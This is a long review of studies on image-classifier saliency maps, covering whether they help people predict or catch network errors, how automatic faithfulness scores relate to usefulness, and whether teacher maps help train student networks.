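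Selvaraju and colleagues also measured faithfulness. They covered patches of 2,510 photos and correlated the change in the class score with the map. The rank correlation was 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM and 0.168 for GuidedBackprop, so the method with the better score also helped people more. With only two methods, though, rankings by faithfulness and by helpfulness would agree half the time by chance.

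*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested whether saliency maps help people predict a network's answers, using a proper control group. The 64 participants, all with technical backgrounds, had to predict whether a VGG-16 would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photos. For each photo, they could study 12 similar examples along with the network's answers. Half of the participants also saw maps of the examples, made with layer-wise relevance propagation. Nobody saw a map of the photo they were asked about, so participants had to work out a general rule.

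Participants with maps made correct forecasts 60.7 percent of the time, compared with 55.1 percent for those without (p = 0.045), a gain of less than one photo in 14. Both groups overestimated the network. Participants predicted that it would be right on 67.3 percent of the photos, but the researchers had chosen photos on which it was right only 42.9 percent of the time. When the network had missed an animal, only 36.7 percent of forecasts were correct, which is worse than guessing.

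The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Participants were asked to list the features they thought the network used. Among those who saw maps, 83.9 percent of the features listed were things a map can highlight, such as legs or ears, compared with 54.6 percent among those who didn't, who more often mentioned the background or colours. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that maps may draw attention away from properties such as contrast and lighting, which can affect the network's answer but don't belong to particular pixels.

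### Catching wrong answers

A person who can tell when a network is wrong can overrule it. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested this with 320 lay users. Each user saw 30 photos with the answer of a ResNet-34 and its confidence, and accepted or rejected the answer. One group got no further help. The others also got one of the following:

- a Grad-CAM map
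- a map from extremal perturbation, which searches for a small set of pixels that gives the class a high score
- a map from a program that marks the most conspicuous object and ignores the classifier
- the three most similar training photos of the predicted class

The pool contained equal numbers of photos the network had classified correctly, unaltered photos it had misclassified, and photos altered to fool it. The table gives the average percentage of correct decisions per user.

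| Help given | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.44 | 61.71 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.85 | 56.67 |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 72.06 | 61.67 |
| Three similar training photos | 76.08 | 57.20 |

Grad-CAM made almost no difference on either task. On ImageNet, the similar photos helped significantly more than Grad-CAM did. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with either the similar photos or extremal perturbation than with confidence alone. Every dog-breed group scored below the roughly 67 percent they would have gotten by rejecting all of the network's answers.

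When Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered photos and weighted the rest by how often they occur in practice, people with heat maps reached up to 88.77 percent accuracy on ImageNet. People who saw only the network's confidence reached 84.79 percent, and the network alone, with answers accepted above a confidence threshold, reached 80.79 percent. But people with the map that ignores the classifier also did better than the network alone. They tended to reject more answers, which helps whenever the network is wrong, so a map can improve accuracy without being faithful.

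The researchers repeated the ImageNet task with 11 machine-learning experts. The five who used Grad-CAM were right in 68.00 percent of their decisions, while the six who used similar photos were right in 76.67 percent. The groups are tiny, but the results show no sign that expertise made Grad-CAM more useful for this task.

Nguyen and colleagues then checked whether localization scores predict how much a map helps users. For 150 correctly classified photos from each collection, they compared each map with a hand-drawn box, using the pointing game and two measures of overlap, and correlated the scores with users' accuracy. The correlations were 0.15 to 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet and between −0.12 and 0.07 in all other cases. The comparison covered only two methods, and because the network had classified every photo correctly, users' accuracy was just the rate at which they accepted its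 answers. The correlations therefore show that a well-placed map hardly made people more willing to accept a right answer, but not whether it helped them reject a wrong one.

#### Belief in wrong predictions

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies with 50 participants each, covering Grad-CAM and three networks with built-in explanations. Participants could not see the class names, so they had to rely on the explanations. In one task, they saw a prediction with its explanation and said whether they believed the prediction. In the other, they saw explanations for four candidate classes and picked the class they thought was correct, so random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. The table shows the results for Grad-CAM in percent.

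| Photos | Network's answer | Believed the prediction | Picked the correct class out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | Right | 72.4 | 71.2 |
| Bird species | Wrong | 67.2 | 26.4 |
| ImageNet | Right | 70.8 | 51.2 |
| ImageNet | Wrong | 55.2 | 30.0 |

People believed wrong predictions about birds almost as often as right ones. When the network was wrong, the four maps gave little or no help in finding the correct class. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations create trust even in wrong predictions. Their results show that people couldn't use the maps to tell right predictions from wrong ones. But no group judged the same predictions without maps, so the results don't show that the maps created the trust. People might believe about two thirds of a classifier's predictions even without maps.

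Kim and colleagues also compared three localization scores with the participants' answers, using only Grad-CAM maps. The correlation between a map's score and people's confidence in the prediction was close to zero, as in the study by Nguyen and colleagues.

Participants still valued explanations. They said they would prefer a network without explanations only if it were more accurate, by 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses and 10.9 points for high-risk uses. Whether people like a map is therefore a poor measure of whether it helps them.

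### Finding faults in a network

Selvaraju and colleagues trained a VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 images of each from a search engine. The network did well on other images from the search engine but was only 82 percent accurate on a separate test set. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The researchers then found that 78 percent of the doctors in the training images were men and 93 percent of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images the same, accuracy rose to 90 percent. The maps led them to the fault, but they were experts studying their own network, and nobody tried to find the fault without maps.

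*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* tested whether other people could do the same. The researchers trained a network on images in which every bird was set against the sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network could then label the backgrounds alone with 97 percent accuracy. The maps revealed the network's reliance on backgrounds. The researchers compared each map with the map of the background alone, leaving out the animal's area. The similarity score (SSIM) was 0.83 for Grad, 0.85 for Grad\*Input and 0.82 for GuidedBackprop, compared with almost 0 for random noise.

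They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photos of dogs with the network's answers and maps, and answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend selling the network. The table gives the median ratings.

| Network | Grad | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
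| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Most participants noticed that the background network's maps did not mark what they expected. Some still recommended the network, and with integrated gradients its median rating was the same as the normal network's. A map can therefore reveal a fault without convincing the viewer that the network is unfit for use. Participants rejected the network with wrong labels more firmly, but mainly because its answers were visibly wrong. Every participant saw maps, so the study doesn't show how much the maps affected their judgments.

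Maps seem poorly suited to finding mislabelled training photos. The same researchers mislabelled 10 percent of the training photos and compared the maps of these photos with maps from a network trained on the right labels. SSIM was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method they tested, so a developer could hardly pick out the mislabelled photos by their maps.

Adebayo and three co-authors returned to the subject in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). Maps led Adebayo's participants to judge networks with a spurious cue more realistically, but not to reject them completely, according to Müller's *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (2024). When networks had other faults, participants tended to ignore the maps and rely on the labels. Maps should be much more useful to people who already suspect the cue. A developer who suspects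 the background only has to check whether the maps highlight it, whereas someone without a suspicion has to notice the pattern, work out what it means and decide that it is serious.

### Six methods in three tasks

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, measured the faithfulness and usefulness of six methods, including Grad, Grad\*Input and Grad-CAM but not GuidedBackprop. They recruited 1,150 online workers. Each participant studied five photos with the network's answers and the maps from one method, then predicted the network's answers to seven new photos without maps. Everyone did this three times. One control group saw no maps, and another saw maps of visually conspicuous areas, unrelated to the network. Each group had about 30 people.

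The researchers used three pairs of classes:

- **Huskies and wolves.** The network relied on the background, such as snow or grass. Half of the photos shown were ones it got wrong, so knowing the animals did not help participants.
- **Two families of leaves.** People can't tell them apart by shape and have to look for details such as the veins or the edge of the leaf.
- **Kit foxes and red foxes.** A ResNet-50 often confused these two ImageNet classes, and again half of the photos shown were errors.

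A method's utility is the accuracy of participants who saw its maps divided by the accuracy of the group without maps, taken over the three sessions. A utility of 1 means the maps did not improve accuracy.

| Method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
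| Grad | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Grad\*Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map unrelated to the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

On huskies and wolves, people with Grad-CAM maps predicted about 82 percent of the network's answers, compared with 62 percent for people without maps. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also helped significantly, but Grad did not. On the leaves, Grad, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped significantly, while Grad-CAM did not. None of the methods helped with the foxes.

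Grad-CAM's coarse maps can show that a network uses the snow, but not which veins of a leaf it uses. This would explain why the order of Grad and Grad-CAM reverses between the husky and leaf tasks. Across the six methods, the correlation between utility in the two tasks is below 0.2, so a single ranking of methods can't predict usefulness in both.

Colin and colleagues measured faithfulness with the deletion test, reversed so that a higher score is better. They describe the relation between this score and utility as weak and possibly negative. In the two tasks where maps helped, the least useful methods had deletion scores among the best. They call this "rather alarming", because researchers use deletion scores to decide which new methods are an improvement.

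The comparison uses six methods, and the fox task adds little evidence because no method helped people there. With six points, a correlation must exceed 0.81 in absolute value to be significant at the usual 5 percent level, so even a fairly strong link could be missed within one task. The result is good evidence that deletion scores can't replace a user study, but it only weakly supports the claim that making maps more faithful makes them less useful.

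They then looked for other reasons why the maps failed on the foxes. One possibility was that the maps were too complicated, so they estimated each map's complexity by how well a standard image-compression program could compress it. Simpler maps were clearly more useful in the husky task, but the leaf task gave no clear result, and the fox maps were no more complex than the others.

A better explanation was that a map shows which part of an image the network uses, but not which features of that part matter. If it marks a dog's ear, the user still doesn't know whether the network is responding to how pointed the ear is or how narrow. To test this, Colin and colleagues measured how alike the marked regions looked for the two classes in each pair. The more alike they looked, the less the maps helped, and the fox regions were very similar under every method. The correlation was strong, but it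 depends largely on differences between three pairs of classes, so it may not hold generally.

### Three methods and seven scores

Few studies have tested GuidedBackprop with users. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared it with Grad-CAM and LIME in an experiment with 166 graduates in information and communication technology. Each participant used one of the three methods. In each of 12 rounds, they saw three photos from one ImageNet class with their saliency maps, estimated what percentage of that class a ResNet-50 classifies correctly, and predicted which of six more photos it would classify correctly.

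| Method | Average error in estimated accuracy | Wrong judgments about single photos |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18.1 points | 37% |
| GuidedBackprop | 20.3 points | 39% |
| LIME | 21.3 points | 40% |

Grad-CAM users estimated accuracy significantly better than GuidedBackprop or LIME users. On single photos, they did significantly better than LIME users but not GuidedBackprop users. The differences were small. No group worked without maps, so we can't tell from this experiment whether any of the methods helped. Users' trust in the maps and satisfaction with them did not differ between the methods. Kares and colleagues had expected GuidedBackprop to do best because they assumed people prefer edges to surfaces.

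They also calculated seven automatic scores for the same maps. Monotonicity measures how closely the map's values match the rise in the class's probability as pixels are added back to the photo. Sensitivity measures how much the map changes when the photo changes slightly.

| Score | Better if | Grad-CAM | GuidedBackprop | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | higher | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
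| Deletion | lower | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Monotonicity | higher | 0.734 | 0.830 | 0.486 |
| Entropy of the map | lower | 10.49 | 9.30 | 10.11 |
| Sparseness | lower, according to the paper | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Sensitivity | lower | 0.91 | 1.67 | 0.90 |
| Share of the map inside the object's box | higher | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

GuidedBackprop has the best value on four of the seven scores, but users did best with Grad-CAM. Kares and colleagues conclude that automatic scores do not match user performance. However, the number of scores on which a method comes first depends on which scores the researchers include. Insertion and deletion are both supposed to measure faithfulness, but Grad-CAM is best on insertion, which matches the users' results, while GuidedBackprop is well ahead on deletion.

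The sparseness row is doubtful because entropy and sparseness are both meant to measure how concentrated a map is, yet they rank the methods in exactly opposite orders. The usual sparseness score, the Gini index, rises as the map is concentrated in fewer pixels. If Kares and colleagues used that version, they interpreted it backwards, and GuidedBackprop does best on five of the seven scores.

#### Scores within one method

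Kares and colleagues also tested whether people did better in rounds where a method's maps had better scores. They fitted a separate model for each pairing of the three methods with the seven scores, using the error in estimated accuracy as the outcome. Of the 21 results, 12 were significant, but only five linked better scores to smaller errors, as expected. These included better deletion scores for GuidedBackprop and LIME, and a larger share of the map inside the object's box for Grad-CAM and GuidedBackprop. For GuidedBackprop, a deletion score that was 0.1 higher, and therefore worse, was associated with an error about 4 points larger.

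Two of the seven unexpected results concern sparseness, and would count as expected if higher sparseness scores mean the opposite of what was assumed. Others are harder to explain. For Grad-CAM and LIME, maps that changed more when the photo changed slightly were associated with better estimates.

These results are weaker than they look because each score has only 12 values per method, one for each class. The statistical models allow for differences between participants but not between classes, so they count many people's answers about the same 12 classes as independent evidence about the score. The correlation could also appear even if nobody looked at the maps, because some classes are easier for both the network and the participants. If people tend to guess a high accuracy, they will make small errors on classes where the accuracy really is high, and the maps of those classes may have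 good deletion scores because the network is confident.

### When maps help, do nothing or do harm

Müller's review covers 68 user studies from 52 publications. Of the 47 studies that compared saliency maps with no maps, 55 percent reported benefits, 70 percent reported null results and 30 percent reported harm. These percentages add up to more than 100 because one study can report different results for different conditions. They don't measure the size of the effects, and the review includes studies with weak methods. Only about half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis.

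The task mattered more than the choice of saliency method. Maps helped most consistently when people were looking for a bias or another fault in a network. They also helped people learn to classify unfamiliar things when people saw the maps as feedback during training and were tested afterwards. They did not help people understand why a network confuses two similar classes.

Saliency maps rarely helped people classify a photo themselves, whether the task was easy or hard and whether the users were laypeople or experts. Most studies that seemed to show a benefit compared maps with random guessing, which is easy to beat. In one medical study, maps improved doctors' diagnoses when a disease was present, but led them to diagnose disease in healthy patients.

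Müller also found that the effect of the maps depends on whether the network is right. In tasks about the network, maps were usually more helpful when its answer was wrong, because they could show people that it had relied on the wrong area. Maps helped in tasks about the photo only when the network was right. A map of a wrong answer draws attention to the wrong area, and people may repeat the network's mistake.

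### Why the link between scores and usefulness is weak

One reason may be that researchers have compared too few methods to find a link. Selvaraju and colleagues provide both kinds of measurement for two methods, Kares and colleagues for three, and Colin and colleagues for six. With three methods, a correlation would have to exceed 0.99 to be significant. Correlations across photos or classes use more data, but they show whether one method's higher-scoring maps help more than its lower-scoring ones, not whether higher-scoring methods help more.

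The scores are also poor measures of what users need. Localization scores measure plausibility, so they were unlikely to predict whether people would catch errors. A deletion score does reflect the network's behavior, but only on one photo. To predict the network's answer on a new photo, people need a rule that holds across photos. They also have to be able to see that rule in the maps, and a grainy map may be too hard to read even if it ranks the pixels well.

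People can also draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate map. Müller cites evidence that they assume the marked features are relevant when the prediction is correct and irrelevant when it is wrong, although the network may have used them in both cases. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, participants noticed that the maps marked unexpected places, but some still approved the network. Better maps wouldn't correct such mistakes, though teaching people how to read them might.

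The best-supported explanation is that many of the tasks don't depend on knowing which part of the image the network uses. In the dog-breed task, knowing that the network used the dog didn't help users. A map unrelated to the network did no worse than Grad-CAM there, so faithfulness could hardly have made a difference. In the husky task, where all users needed to know was that the network relied on the background, Grad-CAM had a utility of 1.34, compared with 0.95 for the unrelated map.

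Experiments with deliberately bad maps fit this explanation. Müller describes a study in which people estimated a person's age from a photo, and distorted maps worked as well as normal ones. Users already knew to look at the face, and the map couldn't show them how many years a wrinkle adds. The accuracy of the map mattered a great deal in another study, on visual quality control, where people needed to locate a defect. Misplaced highlights made them perform worse than people without highlights, although the highlights were simulated rather than produced from a real network.

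## Do better maps help train another model?

People bring their own knowledge of dogs and birds to a saliency map, and a study can show each person only a few dozen photos. Researchers can run a more controlled test with a second neural network. They train this network, the student, to imitate another one, the teacher, and give some students the teacher's maps along with its answers. Two students can start from the same weights and see the same examples, so that only the maps differ. Researchers then score the maps by how much better the student with maps imitates the teacher than the student without them.

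### The student test on film reviews

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, ran the test on text:

1. Train a BERT teacher to tell positive from negative film reviews. It was right 93.5 percent of the time.
2. Let the teacher label new reviews, and mark the 10 percent of word pieces that a saliency method ranks highest.
3. Train students on the teacher's labels, with or without the marks.
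4. Give the students unseen reviews without marks, and count how often their answer equals the teacher's, right or wrong.

The student doesn't see the marks in the last step because they can reveal the teacher's answer. Suppose a method marks the first tenth of a review when the teacher's answer is positive and the second tenth when it is negative. A student that saw the marks could match the teacher every time without using the words. Pruthi and colleagues included such a method as a control.

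Some student models learned through attention regularization, which penalizes attention weights that differ from the marks. Others learned to predict the marks as a second task. Both methods can work when the marks are good. When people marked the informative passages, attention regularization with 600 reviews raised a student model's accuracy on human labels from 75.5 to 81.5 percent. Randomly deleting marks reduced the benefit.

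The table compares seven methods. Grad here means the length of the gradient vector for each word piece, and layer conductance is related to integrated gradients but works at an inner layer. BiLSTMs are an older kind of text network. The first two students trained on 1,000 reviews with attention regularization, and the third trained on 4,000 reviews by predicting the marks. The last column averages each method's rank over all seven combinations of student and training approach, where 1 is best and 10 is worst.

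| Marks | BERT | BiLSTM with attention | BiLSTM without attention | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 93.9 | 81.1 | 78.1 | 1.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6 | 80.8 | 78.8 | 2.5 |
| Layer conductance | 92.3 | 81.7 | 79.5 | 3.2 |
| DeepLIFT | 92.0 | 80.2 | 74.8 | 5.3 |
| LIME | 91.3 | 79.5 | 77.1 | 5.7 |
| Grad | 91.6 | 79.0 | 77.3 | 5.9 |
| Grad\*Input | 91.7 | 78.7 | 77.0 | 6.3 |
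| Random | 90.6 | 78.2 | 75.8 | 7.4 |
| None | 91.5 | 78.2 | 71.1 | 8.1 |
| Label trick | 82.8 | 68.0 | 77.4 | 9.2 |

Attention and integrated gradients helped most, and LIME and the two plain gradient methods helped least. The ranking was fairly stable across combinations of student and training approach. Kendall's rank correlation between two combinations averaged 0.52, so about three quarters of the pairs of methods were ranked in the same order. The correlation was 0.95 when the researchers changed only settings such as the learning rate.

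Pruthi and colleagues ran a deletion test, in which they removed the marked words and measured the change in the teacher's output. LIME came first, unlike in the student test. They suggest that LIME has an advantage in deletion tests because it builds its explanations from reviews with missing words. They also tried the student test on 30 people, but found no significant differences between LIME, attention and random marks.

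### Other tasks change the order

*Learning to Scaffold* (Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) extended the test to photos, using a vision transformer and CIFAR-100. It also tested film reviews and a network that rates translation quality. The table gives the median of five students. The first two columns show the percentage of answers that match the teacher's, and the last shows the correlation between the student's and teacher's ratings.

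| Teacher's map | CIFAR-100, 2,250 photos | Film reviews, 2,000 | Translation ratings, 2,100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2 | 84.8 | 0.746 |
| Grad | 81.0 | 84.8 | 0.807 |
| Grad\*Input | 80.9 | 83.8 | 0.685 |
| Integrated gradients | 80.2 | 84.2 | 0.669 |
| Attention, all layers | 82.5 | 90.1 | 0.812 |

On photos, no gradient method helped, and integrated gradients did worst. On translation ratings, Grad helped almost as much as attention, while Grad\*Input and integrated gradients made results worse. The number of examples also matters. Grad\*Input raised agreement on film reviews by three points with 500 reviews but lowered it by two with 1,000.

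Attention maps had an advantage in this experiment because the student learned from all of the teacher's maps by adjusting its own attention, and an attention map is a natural target for that. This can't be the whole explanation, because attention marks also helped the BiLSTM without attention in the earlier study.

*Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods by feeding a teacher's maps into the attention layers of students that translate into English. Its results suggest that the form of a map matters a great deal. On BLEU, which scores the overlap between two translations from 0 to 100, a German-English student without maps got 54.6 against the teacher's own translations. With the best way of adding each kind of map, the score rose to about 66.5 for Grad and Grad\*Input, 67.3 for integrated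 gradients and 75.4 for attention. Grad\*Input computed at the encoder's last layer reached 70.0, so the layer mattered more than the choice among the three gradient methods.

They then trained another transformer to reproduce each method's maps. The more accurately it identified a method's three most important source words for each translated word, the more that method's maps had helped the students, with correlations between 0.88 and 0.97. A method's maps may therefore help students because a transformer can easily produce similar ones, which doesn't make the maps faithful.

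We should also treat these gains with caution because the students received the maps at test time. Each map has a column for every word of the teacher's translation, so it reveals the translation's length and some information about its word order. Pruthi and colleagues withheld their marks at test time to prevent this kind of leak.

### Matching Grad-CAM maps on photos

Knowledge distillation trains a small network to reproduce the class probabilities of a larger one. Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Good Teachers Explain*, add a second aim, that the two networks' maps should match:

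L = L_KD + λ · [1 − cos(E_T, E_S)]

L_KD is the ordinary distillation loss. E_T and E_S are the teacher's and student's Grad-CAM maps for the class the teacher predicts, and λ weights the second term. If the teacher's map is (4, 1, 0, 0) and the student's is (0, 1, 4, 0), the cosine is 0.06 and the term in brackets is 0.94. If the student's map is (2, 1, 0, 0), the term in brackets falls to 0.02, because the cosine does not depend on the overall strength of the maps.

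The table gives results, in percent, for a ResNet-34 teacher and a ResNet-18 student on ImageNet. Agreement is the share of photos that both networks put in the same class.

| Training photos per class | Accuracy without maps | Accuracy with maps | Agreement without maps | Agreement with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 49.8 | 54.9 | 55.5 | 61.7 |
| 200 | 63.1 | 64.1 | 71.9 | 73.2 |
| All | 71.8 | 71.8 | 81.2 | 81.6 |

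The maps helped most when photos were scarce. With the full training set, the student could learn nearly as much from the teacher's probabilities alone.

A second experiment tested whether a teacher's maps help a student learn which evidence to use. In the training photos of Waterbirds-100, every waterbird appears over water and every landbird over land, so a student can classify them using only the background. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used a teacher they had trained in earlier work to look at the bird, then tested the students on birds against the wrong background. Four kinds of student classified 20.5 to 27.5 percent of these photos correctly without maps, and 32.2 to 37.8 percent with them. The maps clearly helped, but guessing between the two classes would give about 50 percent, so the students still relied heavily on the background. The teacher reached only 61.2 percent.

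Ordinary distillation does not reliably preserve map quality. *Evaluating the Quality of Saliency Maps for Distilled Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wilfling, Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich, 2024) found that a small network's Grad-CAM maps generally scored lower on faithfulness and localization after distillation than after normal training, but it tested only one pair of architectures. In *Transferring Visual Explanations* (2026), distillation with suitable settings preserved Grad-CAM's localization, but Guided Grad-CAM fell below the undistilled baseline in every setting. In a separate comparison, a vision transformer student improved on both.

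### Teaching with class maps alone

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Class Attention Transfer Based Knowledge Distillation*, went further and trained students on maps without any labels or class probabilities. They used class activation maps, which in these networks average to the logit of their class. For each of the K classes, the student tries to match the teacher's map after both maps are averaged down to a small grid and scaled to length 1:

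L_CAT = (1/K) Σ_i ‖ A_i^T / ‖A_i^T‖ − A_i^S / ‖A_i^S‖ ‖²

Here A_i^T and A_i^S are the teacher's and student's reduced maps for class i. On CIFAR-100, a small network trained normally reached 70.5 percent accuracy. Trained only on maps, it reached 72.5 percent with a teacher that was 72.3 percent accurate, and 76.2 percent with one that was 79.3 percent accurate.

Guo and colleagues conclude that a network can learn to classify by learning where the distinctive regions of each class are. They found that 2 by 2 maps usually worked better than larger ones, and that reducing every value to 0 or 1 lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

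However, the maps may reveal more than location. Scaling removes a map's overall magnitude but keeps the signs of its values. For example, a likely class's map of (4, 3, 2, 3) becomes about (0.65, 0.49, 0.32, 0.49), and an unlikely class's map of (−1, −2, −1, −2) becomes about (−0.32, −0.63, −0.32, −0.63). The student can still learn from the signs which class the teacher scores higher. This objection is weaker for the maps of zeros and ones, if each map had its own threshold.

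Guo and colleagues add the map loss to normal training on labels. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues converted this method into their own, one change at a time, with 50 ImageNet photos per class. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Change | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Class attention transfer with 2 by 2 maps | 32.2 |
| Use 7 by 7 maps | 24.4 |
| Raise the weight of the map loss to compensate for map size | 35.0 |
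| Learn the teacher's probabilities instead of labels; match only the predicted class's map | 53.1 |
| Use Grad-CAM instead of class activation maps | 52.9 |

The fourth row combines two changes, but distillation without any maps scored 49.8 percent, so most of the improvement probably comes from the teacher's probabilities. Grad-CAM and class activation maps did equally well, as expected, since the two methods are nearly identical in a ResNet. The second and third rows suggest that small maps may have looked better partly because the loss gave them more weight.

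### Could almost any map help?

A map can improve a student even if it contains no information about the teacher, because an extra task or penalty can act as regularization, which keeps a network from fitting its training examples too closely. This seems to have happened with the BiLSTM without attention. Random marks raised its agreement with the teacher from 71.1 to 75.8 percent, and Grad marks added only another 1.5 points. Random marks did not help the BERT student, so regularization cannot explain its gains from attention and integrated gradients.

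*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) gives a much clearer case, in networks that answer questions about photos. Two training methods, HINT and SCR, push a network's gradients towards regions that people consider relevant. The test set had a different mix of answers from the training set, so a network that had only learned which answers were common in training did badly.

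| Regions used in training | HINT, test accuracy | SCR, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary network) | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Relevant | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, new in every round | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The gain did not come from the regions. Accuracy on the training set fell, and a simple penalty on all answers that used no regions reached 48.9 percent on the test set. These regions came from people rather than a teacher network, but the experiment shows why any gain from maps should be compared with the gain from wrong maps. Neither Parchami-Araghi and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues report this comparison.

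For Grad, we can calculate part of the effect. Suppose we add random noise ξ with mean 0 and variance σ² to every pixel and train a student's logit S to match the teacher's logit T. For small noise, the average squared error is about

(T(x) − S(x))² + σ² · ‖∇T(x) − ∇S(x)‖²

The second term is the mismatch between the two Grad maps, so matching them has much the same effect as training on noisy copies of each photo, as *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching* (2018) points out. The student does learn how the teacher's logit changes near the photo. But if we replace the teacher's gradient with zero, the term becomes a penalty on the student's gradient, which regularizes the student without a teacher. *Paying More Attention to Attention* (2016), which proposed matching gradients in this way, notes the similarity between gradient matching and this penalty. A student trained with the penalty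 would be the right control for one trained to match the teacher's Grad maps.

### Do the earlier tests predict which maps teach well?

None of these studies measured class discriminativeness or ran a weight-randomization test on the maps it used for teaching, so any link between those tests and how well a map helps train another model has to be inferred from results on other networks. Attention is a strong counterexample to a simple link. A text classifier's attention map is the same for every class, and randomizing only the output layer would not change it. Yet attention maps helped most on film reviews, while Grad and Grad\*Input maps, which do respond to the class and the output layer, helped little.

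On photos, the evidence about class dependence is mixed. Guo and colleagues compared their class maps with older maps that add up a layer's activations without using the class. On CIFAR-100, one student reached 78.3 percent with class maps and 71.7 percent with the older maps. But with 50 ImageNet photos per class, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues got 32.2 percent with class maps and 38.3 percent with the older ones. With another family of networks, class maps again did better, reaching 53.1 percent compared with 41.9 percent. The two methods also differ in how many maps they transfer and from which layers, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of class dependence.

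Grad-CAM's success with Waterbirds does not settle the question either. Each photo shows one bird, and the student mainly has to learn to rely on the bird instead of the background. A map that outlined the bird regardless of the class might teach this just as well. GuidedBackprop could produce such a map, but none of these studies used its maps to train a student.

A direct test would give student models maps from all four methods, made by one image classifier and reduced to the same grid, with the training weight tuned separately for each method. Other students would get maps from the wrong photo, for the wrong class, or from a teacher with a randomized output layer. If wrong-photo maps helped as much as the right ones, the gain would come from regularization. If only the wrong-class maps failed to help, a map's ability to distinguish classes would matter for teaching.
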